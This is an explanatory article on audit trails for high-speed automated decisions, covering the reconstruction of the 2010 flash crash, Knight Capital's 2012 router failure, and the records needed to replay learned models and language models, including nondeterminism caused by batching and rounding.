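# Audit trails and the reconstruction of high-speed automated decisions

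## What audit trails are for when decisions are too fast to watch

An audit trail is a set of records that lets an outsider follow a decision from its start to its effects. The main concern here is decisions that machines make on their own, such as buying shares, braking a car, disconnecting a faulty power line or turning down a loan application. Some of these machines act within thousandths of a second. Others take longer over each case but handle too many for any staff to read. Either way, anyone checking whether the machine acted properly has to do so afterwards, using only what somebody arranged to record beforehand.

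Aircraft, cars and power grids have recorders for this reason. Much of the vocabulary comes from financial markets, because they have a particularly long history of rules about such records and public argument about their quality.

### A program that sends 300 orders a second

Suppose a firm runs a program that sends 300 orders a second to the stock market, each an instruction to buy or sell a security such as a share. The regular session on US stock exchanges lasts six and a half hours, so the program sends about seven million orders a day. A supervisor who spent ten seconds on each order would need about 19,500 hours, or nearly ten years of full-time work, to review one day's orders.

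Having the supervisor watch a screen with one hand on the off switch also works badly, because people react too slowly. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, recount that Francis Galton measured reaction times to a visual signal below 190 milliseconds in young people, and that recent large studies have found longer ones. In 190 milliseconds the program sends another 57 orders. That time covers only responding to a signal, not judging whether an order was sensible.

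The firm also cannot slow the program down to human speed, because its competitors would trade first. When the price of a share changes, fast traders race to deal at the old price before anyone withdraws it. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) studied these races using message data from the London Stock Exchange. Shares in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies there, had about one race a minute each, and races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Galton's young people took about 20,000 to 40,000 times as long to press a button.

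Firms should still set limits in advance, such as a maximum order size, and have a second program enforce them. But a limit catches only the problems its author thought of, and someone still has to check afterwards whether it worked. Spot checks can miss a fault that doesn't lie in any single order. *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), a rule document from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading in the US, gives the example of "order layering". A trader enters many orders without meaning to trade on them, so that others see what looks like heavy buying or selling. When the others react and the price moves, the trader profits from a real order and cancels the rest. A reviewer who checked only one of the cancelled orders would see nothing odd about it.

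Ordinary office computers posed the same difficulty long ago. *An Introduction to Computer Security*, a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, says that reading the records by hand as they arrive is almost never feasible on a large system with many users. Volumes are now far larger. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), the US database of order events in stocks and listed options, took in 154 trillion events in 2024.

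### Brokers, venues and regulators

An ordinary investor usually gives an order to a broker, which the CFTC (the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US futures regulator) defines in its glossary as a person who earns a fee or commission for executing customers' orders. Many brokers also trade for themselves, and US rules then call them broker-dealers. The broker sends the order, whole or in pieces, to one or more trading venues, which are exchanges or other systems where orders meet. Along the way, someone may reroute the order, change its price or size, cancel it, or execute it, which means that a trade takes place.

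Each venue keeps an order book, the list of unexecuted buy and sell orders there at a given moment. Suppose the book for a stock holds two buy orders, one for 300 shares at $20.00 and one for 1,000 shares at $19.90. A market order then arrives to sell 500 shares at whatever price is available. It sells 300 shares at $20.00 and the remaining 200 at $19.90. The best price a seller can get has dropped by ten cents, although nobody has learned anything new about the company. If the first buyer had cancelled a moment earlier, all 500 shares would have sold at $19.90. Investigators want the whole book and not just a list of trades because an order's effect depends on which other orders are in the book when it arrives.

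The SEC supervises securities, such as shares and options on them, and the CFTC supervises futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something on a later date at a price fixed now. A trading program can sell a future on a share index and the shares in that index almost simultaneously, so one strategy can fall under both federal agencies. The SEC acknowledges that some of the activity it needs to understand involves products outside its jurisdiction.

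Self-regulatory organisations do much of the daily policing. They are the exchanges and FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees brokers. Each must enforce the securities laws and its own rules on its members, under SEC oversight. In April 2026 the SEC listed 26 exchanges besides FINRA. A single order can therefore leave records at a firm, a broker and several venues, with different organisations responsible for monitoring each.

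### From a pile of logs to a trail

A log is a machine-written list of events, each with a time and some details. *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023) similarly describes it as a record of entries, each about one observable occurrence in a computer system. Nearly every computer writes logs, and most firms have far more than anyone reads.

Possessing logs is not the same as possessing an audit trail. Return to the trading program and suppose it decides to sell 500 shares. Four machines write something down:

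| Machine | Time on its own clock | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Trading program | 10:15:02.114 | Order 7731, sell 500, sent to broker |
| Broker | 10:15:02.109 | Client 88, sell 500; sent 300 to Venue A and 200 to Venue B |
| Venue A | 10:15:02.121 | Order Q9 from broker, sold 300 at $20.00 |
| Venue B | 10:15:02.117 | Order K52 from broker, sold 200 at $19.96 |

An engineer at the trading firm who knows the systems could probably piece this together on a quiet day, but an outsider could not do so with confidence. Nothing ties order 7731 to Q9 or K52, and if the broker sent forty sell orders for the same share in that second, the outsider would have to guess which was which. The recorded times show the broker receiving the order five milliseconds before the program sent it. No entry gives the reason for the sale.

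Yet each of the four entries above, taken alone, comes close to what NIST asks of an event record, which is the time, the user, the command that set the event off and the result. The entries lack links to one another. If each machine recorded the order number it received beside the one it assigned, if all four clocks agreed to within a known margin, and if the program recorded the price it had seen and the rule it applied, an outsider could trace the reason forward to the order and the two sales, or trace a sale at $19.96 back to the reason.

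Published definitions of the audit trail tend to focus on reconstructing events. ATIS's glossary for the telecommunications industry defines an audit trail as data forming "a logical path linking a sequence of events". The PCI Security Standards Council, which writes security standards for the payment card industry, requires that the trail be independently verifiable and sufficient to permit reconstruction. Independent verification matters because if only the firm's own engineer can read the records, an outsider has to trust the engineer's account, and a firm under investigation may not be trustworthy.

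Reconstruction means using records to rebuild the sequence of events and the conditions of a past period. The SEC uses the term for its staff's efforts to collect detailed order and trade data, often from many sources, and recreate what happened in a market and what state the market was in. The standard example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Investigators need both the sequence and the conditions, because even a perfect list of trades in the right order would not show how many buyers were waiting in the order book when a large sale arrived.

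### Four uses

Most audit trails go unread. NIST compares trails kept this way to an insurance policy, because the owner maintains them but consults them only after something has gone wrong. Owners and regulators then use trails for different purposes, and a trail that serves one purpose well can be nearly worthless for another.

The most obvious use of an audit trail is to find the cause of an event, and the records can contradict a popular explanation. In a "mini flash crash", a share's price jumps or falls sharply within milliseconds, which is often blamed on fast trading programs reacting to one another in a loop. Using market data, Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018) found in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* that a single market order caused the largest part of the price change in at least 60 per cent of the cases they observed. Market data doesn't show why anyone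 sent such an order, so an investigator would also need the sender's own records.

To hold someone responsible for a decision, investigators need to know who that person is. In 2012, the SEC complained that exchanges' audit trails generally identified the broker-dealer that handled an order but not the customer behind it. As a result, a broker's combined orders could look like manipulation when no single customer had done anything wrong, and a real manipulator's orders could be hidden among those of other customers. The SEC concluded that, without a single identifier for each customer across all brokers, no amount of technical skill would uncover a scheme spread over accounts at several of them. For automated decisions, the name on the account may not be enough either, since a court could want to know who approved the program and who switched it on. Audit trails can also discourage misconduct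 before any investigation starts, since people who know that a system records their actions are less likely to try to get around the rules, as NIST points out.

Compensating people who were harmed requires knowing who lost how much and reaching the money in time. The SEC describes "quick-hit" schemes whose organisers try to move the proceeds out of the reach of US law enforcement as soon as the trades settle, which in 2012 typically took three days. If an exchange or FINRA spots the scheme before then, the SEC can seek a freeze on the assets. After that, victims may get nothing even if the audit trail proves the fraud. Honest errors raise a milder version of the problem. An exchange can cancel, or "bust", a trade it considers a mistake, but it has to work out which trades the mistake affected, and each cancellation also affects the party on the other side.

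Correcting the system is possibly the most valuable of the four purposes. A firm wants to know whether an operator gave a bad instruction or the software mishandled a good one, and according to NIST's handbook, an audit trail can often show which. Self-regulatory organisations look for recurring problems and may write new rules to address them. None of this requires the name of the person at fault, and an engineer can correct a fault more easily with a thousand anonymous examples of it than with one example and an admission of responsibility.

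These uses can conflict. Records that help an engineer fix a program may also help a regulator fine the firm, so a firm that fears a fine has a motive to record as little as the rules allow. This is one reason the subject involves so much law.

### What makes the records good enough

In the 2012 rule document, the SEC named four qualities of market data that it and the self-regulatory organisations relied on to do their work, and it had many examples of failures to draw on.

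*Accuracy* means that the data about a particular order or trade are correct. Sometimes one broker reported sending an order to a second broker, the second reported nothing, and neither corrected its report, so the mismatch stayed in the record permanently. FINRA estimated that about 0.5 per cent of each day's reportable events went unmatched in the winter of 2011–12. Based on the SEC's volume figures, that is roughly a million events a day.

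*Completeness* means that the data cover all the activity of interest in enough detail. The "electronic blue sheets" that brokers gave regulators on request listed only executed trades, so they omitted cancelled orders, and they recorded the date of each trade but not the time. Aquilina and colleagues could study trading races only because they had the messages that firms sent to the exchange, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. Even good order book data omit these failed attempts, so a researcher using them cannot tell that a race took place.

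*Accessibility* concerns how practical it is to assemble and reconcile the data, and whether every regulator with a proper interest can get them. In 2012 each self-regulatory organisation had direct access only to its own audit trail. The SEC had to request data, wait days or weeks for the replies and convert the various formats before it could begin its analysis.

*Timeliness* covers both when the data arrive and how long they take to process. FINRA typically began its checks across firms five business days after it received the data. By then, the organiser of a short-lived scheme could already have moved the money.

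An investigator can also ask the questions in this list outside markets, when examining a car's recorder or the files of an agency that scores benefit claims. But this is a regulator's list, and it assumes the investigator has a right to see the records. It also does not include tampering as its own item, while the NIST handbook treats it as a separate danger because intruders may alter the records to hide what they did.

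The four qualities can also conflict. FINRA's data came late partly because they had so many errors. Finding formatting errors in a broker's report took about a day, and finding contradictions in its content took two more business days. The broker then had up to five business days to send a corrected file. A regulator who wanted the data sooner would have had to accept more errors.

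## Why the 2010 flash crash took months to reconstruct

US share prices had been drifting down for most of 6 May 2010 amid worry about European government debt, and at about 2:40 p.m. they began to plunge. The Dow Jones Industrial Average and the S&P 500, two indexes of large companies' shares, lost about 5 per cent in five minutes and recovered the loss within about ten more. More than 300 stocks and exchange-traded funds lost over 60 per cent, and the SEC found many trades at a penny or less in stocks that had traded at $30 or more moments earlier.

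Researchers still dispute what set off the fall, including how much one trader, Navinder Sarao, contributed to it with deceptive orders. In 2010, investigators first had to establish what had happened and in what sequence. Doing this for the stock market took them most of the summer.

### From the preliminary report to the final one

On the day of the crash, the SEC and CFTC issued a joint statement promising to publish their findings (SEC, 2010). Their *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010) followed on 18 May. By then the SEC's staff had the price, time and volume of trades covering more than 19 billion shares in over 7,800 securities, and the best buying and selling prices for those securities on each exchange for each millisecond of the day. The CFTC's staff had more than 25 gigabytes of futures records in over 307,000 files.

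This was enough to chart when and how far each index and stock had fallen. The staffs reported no evidence that a mistyped order, hackers or terrorists had caused the crash, though they did not completely rule these out. But they could not explain why the buyers had disappeared. To do that, they needed the full order books, including all the orders waiting below the best price. They were still collecting the order books for stocks.

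The analysis of the futures market shows why the best prices alone were not enough. Much of the attention fell on the E-Mini, a future on the S&P 500 index, which had dropped at the same time as the shares. By early July, the CFTC's staff had a detailed analysis of its whole order book. Berman (2010), an SEC adviser who worked on the investigation, described the result in a speech, *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*. Within about a tenth of one per cent of the current price, the number of contracts that traders were offering to buy and sell stayed steady through the morning and most of the afternoon. Further from the price, buyers were leaving. Orders to buy fell from about 100,000 contracts at the start of the day to fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon, 15,000 at 2:40 and about 1,000 some four minutes later.

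A list of trades would have been just as unhelpful. The CFTC already knew in May that a single firm had sold 75,000 E-Mini contracts between 2:32 and 2:51. Half of those sales came after 2:45, when the price was recovering, so Berman thought it would have been premature to conclude from prices and volumes that the firm had played a leading role.

The next question was whether buyers had left the stock market in the same way and, if so, whether they had left before or after the futures buyers. Answering it took much longer. SEC staff began collecting stock order books in June and did not have everything in one database until mid-August. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, an index of the official documents, gives 30 September as the release date of the final joint report, and the SEC (2010) announced the report a day later.

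In 2012 the SEC wrote that its staff had needed nearly five months to complete an accurate picture of the stock order books, but Berman said the data work took three months. The five months seem to run from the crash to the final report, so they probably include analysis and checking as well as assembling the data.

### One futures exchange, many stock venues

According to the SEC (2010) transcript, CFTC staff told the first meeting of the joint CFTC-SEC advisory committee on 24 May that the E-Mini trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where one program matches all the orders. The staff therefore had one format to read and one set of order numbers to follow, and could see every cancellation and who had made it. But the records did not name the accounts behind trades made during the day, so the CFTC had to ask the firms that handled them.

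Stocks trade in many places at once. CME Group, which runs the Chicago exchange, noted in its account of the crash that nobody could directly compare the depth of the futures and stock order books, because the stock market has no central book. In 2010 each exchange also had its own file format and its own rules for what an audit trail should contain.

To rebuild a book from order records, investigators start with an empty list and work through the day, adding each new order, changing its size when somebody modifies it, and removing it when it is cancelled or executed. Berman told the committee that to do this, his staff would have to "pretend to be an exchange for the day". One missing record can leave the book wrong for hours. Suppose someone enters an order at 10:00 to buy 10,000 shares and cancels it at 10:05. If the cancellation is missing from the records, the rebuilt book still shows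 a buyer for 10,000 shares at 2:45, in the middle of the crash.

### Records made for other purposes

The SEC could not simply look up the stock orders of 6 May, because its records came from systems that regulators had set up for narrower jobs. The oldest was blue sheets, which until the late 1980s were questionnaires that regulators mailed to brokers to fill in by hand. Brokers later sent the same kind of information electronically, and in 2010 blue sheets were still regulators' only source of customer names.

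Blue sheets suited an inquiry into who had bought one company's shares before a takeover. A Senate report had warned in 1990 that the system was not designed for reconstructing trading. The sheets omitted cancelled orders and the times of trades, and they were slow to collect. Reconstructing one day's trading in one stock could take hundreds of requests, one to each broker. A broker that combined several trades and charged its customers the average price usually reported only the average, not the individual trades. Customers' names also did not match across brokers, and Berman warned the committee that one hedge fund could appear under five names.

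The exchanges and FINRA had their own audit trails, which did include orders. The three main ones were OATS, for shares listed on Nasdaq or traded outside the exchanges; OTS, for shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and its sister exchange NYSE Amex; and COATS, for options. In its proposal for a single market-wide trail, published later that May, the SEC (2010) recounted that these trails came out of settlements in 1996, 1999 and 2000 respectively. Each time, the SEC had accused the organisations concerned of failing to police their own members, and the settlement required them to build a trail. Each trail was a remedy for failings in a particular market, so it is not surprising that they did not fit together.

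| Source in May 2010 | What it held | What a reconstruction still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Blue sheets | Executed trades and customers' names, on request | Orders, cancellations and times |
| Equity cleared reports | Daily number of trades and volume in each stock, by the firm that settled them | Orders, times and customers |
| OATS | Orders handled by FINRA members in Nasdaq-listed and off-exchange shares | Market makers' own orders, and what happened after an order reached an exchange |
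| OTS | Orders in NYSE-listed and NYSE Amex-listed shares | What happened after an order went to another venue |
| COATS | Orders in listed options | Anything about shares |

Two gaps in OATS mattered a great deal in this case. It did not cover NYSE-listed shares, which include those of many of the largest US companies, and FINRA did not obtain approval to extend it to all exchange-listed stocks until November 2010, six months after the crash. It also left out the orders that market makers, the firms that continually offer to buy and sell, placed on their own account. Many people in the industry suspected from the start that professional traders had stopped buying, but OATS lacked the orders that would have shown whether market makers were among them.

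The exchanges pooled some information through the Intermarket Surveillance Group, a body for sharing data between regulators. But the group's audit trail left out orders away from the best price, which the E-Mini analysis had relied on. In 2003 Nasdaq complained to the SEC that the group's data arrived two days late with times from unsynchronised clocks, and asked the SEC to make every self-regulatory organisation adopt a trail like OATS. The SEC invited comments that year and the next. Some respondents supported a uniform trail and others worried about the cost to brokers. The SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail on 26 May 2010, less than three weeks after the crash.

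### Orders counted more than once

Some exchanges kept no order-book data or could not supply any. The SEC's staff tried to rebuild those exchanges' books by merging OATS with audit trails from several exchanges. The merged data was accurate enough to show trading in a particular stock over a particular period, but not to rebuild the books. One of the two major problems the SEC later named was that its staff could not find and remove duplicate orders.

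Rerouting is the likeliest source of duplicates. An exchange that received an order gave it a number, but if it sent the order on to another exchange, no rule required the number to go with it. The second exchange assigned a new one. The following records, all invented, concern one stock:

| Source | Time | Order number | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker's report to OATS | 14:44:10.201 | B118 | Buy 500 at $20.00 |
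| Exchange 1 | 14:44:10.215 | 9043 | Buy 500 at $20.00 |
| Exchange 2 | 14:44:10.230 | K557 | Buy 500 at $20.00 |
| Exchange 2 | 14:44:10.236 | K558 | Buy 500 at $20.00 |

Suppose the broker sent B118 to Exchange 1, which passed it to Exchange 2. Then B118, 9043 and K557 all describe one customer's order, K558 describes another's, and the two customers want 1,000 shares in total. An investigator who counts every record will find buyers for 2,000 shares, while one who treats identical records as copies will find buyers for only 500. The four records don't show which total is closer to the truth.

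Duplicate orders would have mattered less if they had inflated the order book by a constant factor, because investigators could still have seen when buyers left. On 6 May the factor probably changed. Two exchanges stopped sending orders to another, NYSE Arca, shortly before 2:40 p.m., and the NYSE slowed trading in some of its stocks, which may have led traders to send their orders elsewhere. These changes in routing would have changed the number of duplicates, and an investigator could have mistaken that for buyers arriving or leaving.

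The problem persisted for some time despite better organisation. In the winter of 2011–12, after extending OATS, FINRA still could not match about 2 per cent of the OATS data on exchange orders with the exchanges' own data.

### Events out of sequence

The other major problem was that the staff could not put events from different sources into an accurate sequence. The exchanges' records carried times to the millisecond, but the exchanges themselves warned the SEC that an event stamped one millisecond before another had not necessarily happened first. Clocks drift apart, and messages take time to travel. Here are four more invented records:

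| Source | Time | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange 1 | 14:45:12.310 | Order to buy 5,000 at $30.00 cancelled |
| Exchange 2 | 14:45:12.314 | 2,000 shares sold at $29.10 |
| Exchange 1 | 14:45:12.316 | Order to buy 3,000 at $29.95 cancelled |
| Exchange 2 | 14:45:12.321 | 1,000 shares sold at $28.60 |

From the records in this sequence, it appears that a large buyer withdrew and the price then fell for lack of buyers. But if the clock at Exchange 2 runs ten milliseconds fast, its two sales really took place at .304 and .311, so the first sale came before either cancellation. In that case, the buyers may have withdrawn because they saw the price falling. An error of a hundredth of a second can reverse the apparent cause and effect, and it can't be detected from the records alone.

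The staff dealt with this by giving up precision. For the preliminary report, they grouped events by the second. Some charts then seemed to show trades at worse prices than were available elsewhere, which exchanges are supposed to prevent. Berman told the committee that some of these might be events that had fallen on the wrong side of a one-second boundary. By the final report, the staff were working mostly minute by minute. People experienced with the data had told them that trading could not be reconstructed to the millisecond.

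Minute-by-minute data was detailed enough to compare the futures and stock markets, because buyers had been leaving the E-Mini for hours and its final collapse took several minutes. It could not show how fast trading programs had reacted to one another. Procter & Gamble's shares were down 23 per cent in one minute and 36 per cent in the next, when almost 500,000 of them changed hands. Minute-by-minute data does not show the order of the sales and cancellations that produced that drop.

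### Four exchanges and the missing tenth

The SEC's staff eventually gave up on merging the audit trails and used order-book data from the four exchanges that could provide it: Nasdaq, the NYSE, NYSE Arca and BATS. Adding the four books together should not count an order twice, because an order waiting to trade stands in only one exchange's book at a time. Each exchange had already put its own events in sequence, and small differences between the four clocks hardly mattered once the staff were counting by the minute. The work was still slow because the combined data ran to more than 5.3 billion records, and even a small change to the merging method took significant computer time to test.

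The resulting data covered an estimated 90 per cent of the day's trade and order activity. If the missing activity generated records at a similar rate, almost 600 million records were absent. More important, the missing records must have come largely from other exchanges, dark pools (venues that do not display their orders) and internalisers (brokers that fill customers' orders themselves without sending them to an exchange), so they were not a random sample.

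Without data from internalisers, investigators could mistake a change in where orders were filled for a surge in selling. Suppose small investors sell a stock at a steady 1,000 shares a second. An internaliser buys 900 of these itself and passes 100 to the exchanges. If it stops buying, all 1,000 go to the exchanges, whose data show selling rise tenfold although investors are selling at the same rate. By 18 days after the crash, the SEC's staff had emerging evidence that large internalisers had stopped filling orders, but had no information on internalisers' order books to test it with.

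For stocks that traded mainly on the missing venues, the reconstructed book would also look emptier than it was. The missing data casts less doubt on the staff's main conclusion about timing, that buying interest declined in the E-Mini before it did in the S&P 500 stocks and in the largest fund that tracks them. If the missing venues held roughly a tenth of the waiting orders, even a complete withdrawal there would have reduced the market's total by only about a tenth, too little to hide an earlier collapse on the scale of the one in the futures.

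### How much time a consolidated trail would have saved

Berman said in an October 2010 speech that he could have given it a few months sooner with a consolidated audit trail. In 2012 the SEC wrote that such a trail would likely have made the analysis much quicker. The SEC was promoting its own rule both times, so the claim deserves some checking.

A working trail would have removed most of the obstacles on the stock side. The staff would not have had to request data from each exchange, convert the formats or guess which names belonged to the same hedge fund. The trail would have included market makers' own orders and the orders that brokers filled themselves, which should have supplied much of the missing tenth. It would also have eliminated duplicates, provided that the system linked all the records of each order. The sequence of events would have been more accurate but not exact, because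 the rule requires synchronised clocks and no set of clocks agrees perfectly.

The consolidated audit trail would still have left out futures, which lie outside the SEC's jurisdiction. In 2010 this would have caused little delay, because the CFTC had assembled its data in a few weeks and the two staffs could compare the markets minute by minute. It would be a bigger problem if one customer traded both shares and futures, because the trail would identify the customer only on the stock side and someone would have to match that identity to a futures account by hand.

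The CFTC's progress gives a rough idea of the best the SEC could have hoped for. The CFTC had one exchange, one format and a complete order book, and it still took about two months to analyze a single futures contract. The SEC had thousands of stocks to analyze. With similar data, it could plausibly have saved a month or two, and possibly more if analysts had tested their software on such data beforehand, but reaching the same answer by the end of May seems implausible.

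Interviews also slowed the reconstruction. From June to the middle of August, teams of 20 or more SEC staff questioned market makers, high-frequency traders, brokers, fund managers and the exchanges in sessions of several hours each, up to three or four a day. Better data might have let them start earlier and ask sharper questions, but an audit trail of orders would not have shown why firms traded less or stopped. Staff had expected to hear a lot about the exchanges' differing rules. Firms instead said they did so because prices were moving so fast that they could not tell whether the figures on their screens were real or a fault in the data. Some had also reached their own limits on losses or on the size of their holdings.

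## What must be recorded for a decision to be examined later

A firm's own systems can record the reasons for a program's decisions, such as reaching a loss limit. After the flash crash, SEC staff had to collect such reasons in interviews. How much a firm needs to record depends on the system.

The list of what to record is shortest for a program whose rules change only when somebody edits them. It is longer for a model that learned from data, because nobody can read the model's rules from its code, and longer still for an AI agent that looks things up and acts on other systems. Some laws, including the EU's MiFID II rules for trading and the EU AI Act, specify which fields to record. Whatever the list includes, the records are of little use if someone can secretly edit them later.

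### Programs with fixed rules

Suppose a program's only rule is to sell 500 shares of a stock if the price falls below $20.00. To check a sale, an investigator needs the price that the program received and the time it arrived. The official price at that moment is not enough, because a faulty data feed may have delivered $19.98 while the stock was trading at $20.03. An investigator who looked up only the official price would then wrongly conclude that the program broke its rule. Firms also correct their data afterwards, and a database that keeps only the corrected price has lost the price the program received.

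The record also needs the version of the software that ran and its settings, here the $20.00 trigger and the 500-share size. The decision and its effect need separate entries, because the program may order the sale of 500 shares but sell only 300.

Refusals and failures to act are easy to leave out, because they produce no order. If the program was expected to sell and did not, an investigator cannot tell from the order records whether the price never reached the trigger, a limit blocked the sale or the program had crashed. So the program has to record a reason whenever it refuses to act, and write a regular entry to show that it is still running. Human interventions must be recorded too, with the time and the name of whoever paused the program, raised its limit or restarted it. Otherwise an investigator may blame the program's rules for a change that a person made.

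### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital, a US broker-dealer that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a fault in its order router. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how this happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The router, SMARS, took each customer's "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to trading venues until it had bought or sold the full amount. In late July 2012 Knight's staff installed new code in SMARS so that customers could use a new NYSE program for small investors. They meant the code to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once switched Power Peg on.

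Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician did not copy it to one of the eight SMARS servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. On 1 August seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the flag activated Power Peg on the eighth server.

Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another point in the router's code without retesting Power Peg, so when Power Peg ran on the eighth server, nothing stopped it. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others.

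Order records would have let an outsider establish most of what happened. If each child order carried the server's name, they would also have shown that the trouble started on one machine. They would not have shown why that machine differed from the other seven, and the flag could have misled an investigator, because it had the same value on all eight. In these invented records, two customers each want 500 shares and each already has them:

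| Server | Flag | Code that the flag switches on | Shares wanted | Shares bought | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | New NYSE code | 500 | 500 | Stop |
| 8 | Yes | Power Peg | 500 | 500 | Buy 100 more |

Without a record of the software version on each server, two servers appear to have had the same instruction and behaved differently for no reason. A deployment record lists which version each server holds, who installed it and when. A simple one can store a fingerprint of the code, a short number that a computer calculates from the program's contents and that changes whenever the contents do. An investigator can compare the fingerprints from eight servers in seconds.

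Knight's staff needed that comparison. While the router was still trading, they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it. The flag then switched on Power Peg on those servers too, so more customer orders set off runaway trading. Without a record of the removal, an investigator would see the fault spread to other servers partway through the morning and might look for a cause common to all of them, such as bad market data.

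Deployment records also have to go back many years. A list of what each server holds today would show the missed server but not the 2005 change. Without that change, Power Peg might have stopped at 500 shares.

Knight's staff had received some of the evidence before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, a Knight system sent them 97 automatic e-mails that mentioned SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer order. But the account mixed positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where these came from. The SEC concluded that a second person checking the installation, or a procedure for handling the e-mails, could have prevented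 the events. In October 2013 the SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million, in its first case under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to exchanges.

### Models that learn from data

Once Knight's engineers had found the Power Peg code, they could read it and work out what it did. Engineers can find out much less by reading a learned model, because it consists of numbers, often millions or billions of them, that a training process has adjusted until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. The record therefore has to identify those numbers exactly and include the model's inputs and outputs.

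A bank might use a model that scores loan applications from 0 to 1 and refuse any that score below 0.60. One applicant leaves "years in current job" blank. Before the model runs, a preprocessing step fills the blank with the average for past applicants, 6.2 years. The model returns 0.58 and the bank refuses the loan. An investigator who has only the form and the refusal cannot tell whether the filled-in average changed the outcome. The investigator needs the form as submitted, the prepared values, the exact model version, the score and the threshold in force that day. If the bank lowered its threshold to 0.55 the following week, a test with current settings would approve the applicant, and the refusal would look like a malfunction.

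Software that runs after the model can also distort the record. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analysed 2,957 recorded runs of language models on synthetic financial tasks. When the software could not find a valid decision in a model's text, it entered the last option on its list, such as "quarantine", and the logs did not distinguish these defaults from real decisions. For some calls, the logs also recorded a randomness setting of zero that the software had never sent. A recorder therefore has to copy the exact request sent to the model and its raw response, since the configuration file may not match either.

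A model's name often doesn't identify the version that made a decision. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that cloud providers may put a new version behind an unchanged name, and that OpenAI offers a "system fingerprint" field to help customers track these changes. A customer who records only the name could spend weeks testing a model that did not make the decision. Even a customer who records the fingerprint can test the old version only if the provider has kept it.

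Some models keep learning while they are in use. A fraud detector that adjusts itself after every payment may change many times between 10:00 and 10:05, so a version number assigned that morning does not identify the model that made a particular decision. The bank can save all the model's parameters after each update, which is exact but takes a lot of space. Or it can save them once a day, record every later update in order, and reapply those updates to reconstruct the model as it was at 10:05. This works only if the same updates always produce the same parameters, which modern hardware does not guarantee.

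### Replay, and why identical inputs can give different outputs

Replay means running a system again on its recorded inputs to see whether it makes the same decision. It tests whether the record is complete, since a missing input often changes the result. It also lets an investigator change one thing at a time. At Knight, an engineer could have sent a single flagged order through an isolated copy of the eighth server and watched it keep buying. At the bank, an investigator could enter the applicant's real years of employment and see whether the score passed 0.60.

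A fixed program will usually repeat its decision if the record includes everything the program read, including clock times and any random numbers. Language models are harder to replay. They produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software normally draws one at random, so two runs on the same question differ by design. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes the software take the most likely token every time, but the text still often differs between runs.

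The remaining differences come from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A language model performs a huge number of additions for each token, and the chips that run it split the work between many processors.

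An error this small usually doesn't change which token ranks first, because one token is well ahead of the others. But *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two runs on the same question in which the top two tokens changed places. In one run the model gave "know" 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In the other it gave "have" 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent.

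The rounding varies between runs mainly because of batching. To save time, a provider processes many customers' requests together, and the software chooses how to split up the additions based on the number of requests. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, identifies this as the main cause and rejects the common explanation that processors on the chip finish in an unpredictable order. The same batch gives the same result every time, but customers cannot control who else is using the service.

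The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an openly available model, 1,000 times at temperature zero, and collected 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, up to the physicist's date of birth. At the 103rd, 992 gave the birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company substituted routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

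One changed token can alter everything after it, because a language model takes its own earlier text as input. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in batches with other requests. The two outputs usually matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but after it most pairs had almost no matching stretch.

A model's output can also depend on the hardware it runs on. Yuan and colleagues ran four models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, always taking the likeliest token. On one set of competition mathematics problems, one model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic eliminated both variations on that test and nearly eliminated them on the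 others. A record meant to support replay should therefore include the type and number of chips and the numerical precision.

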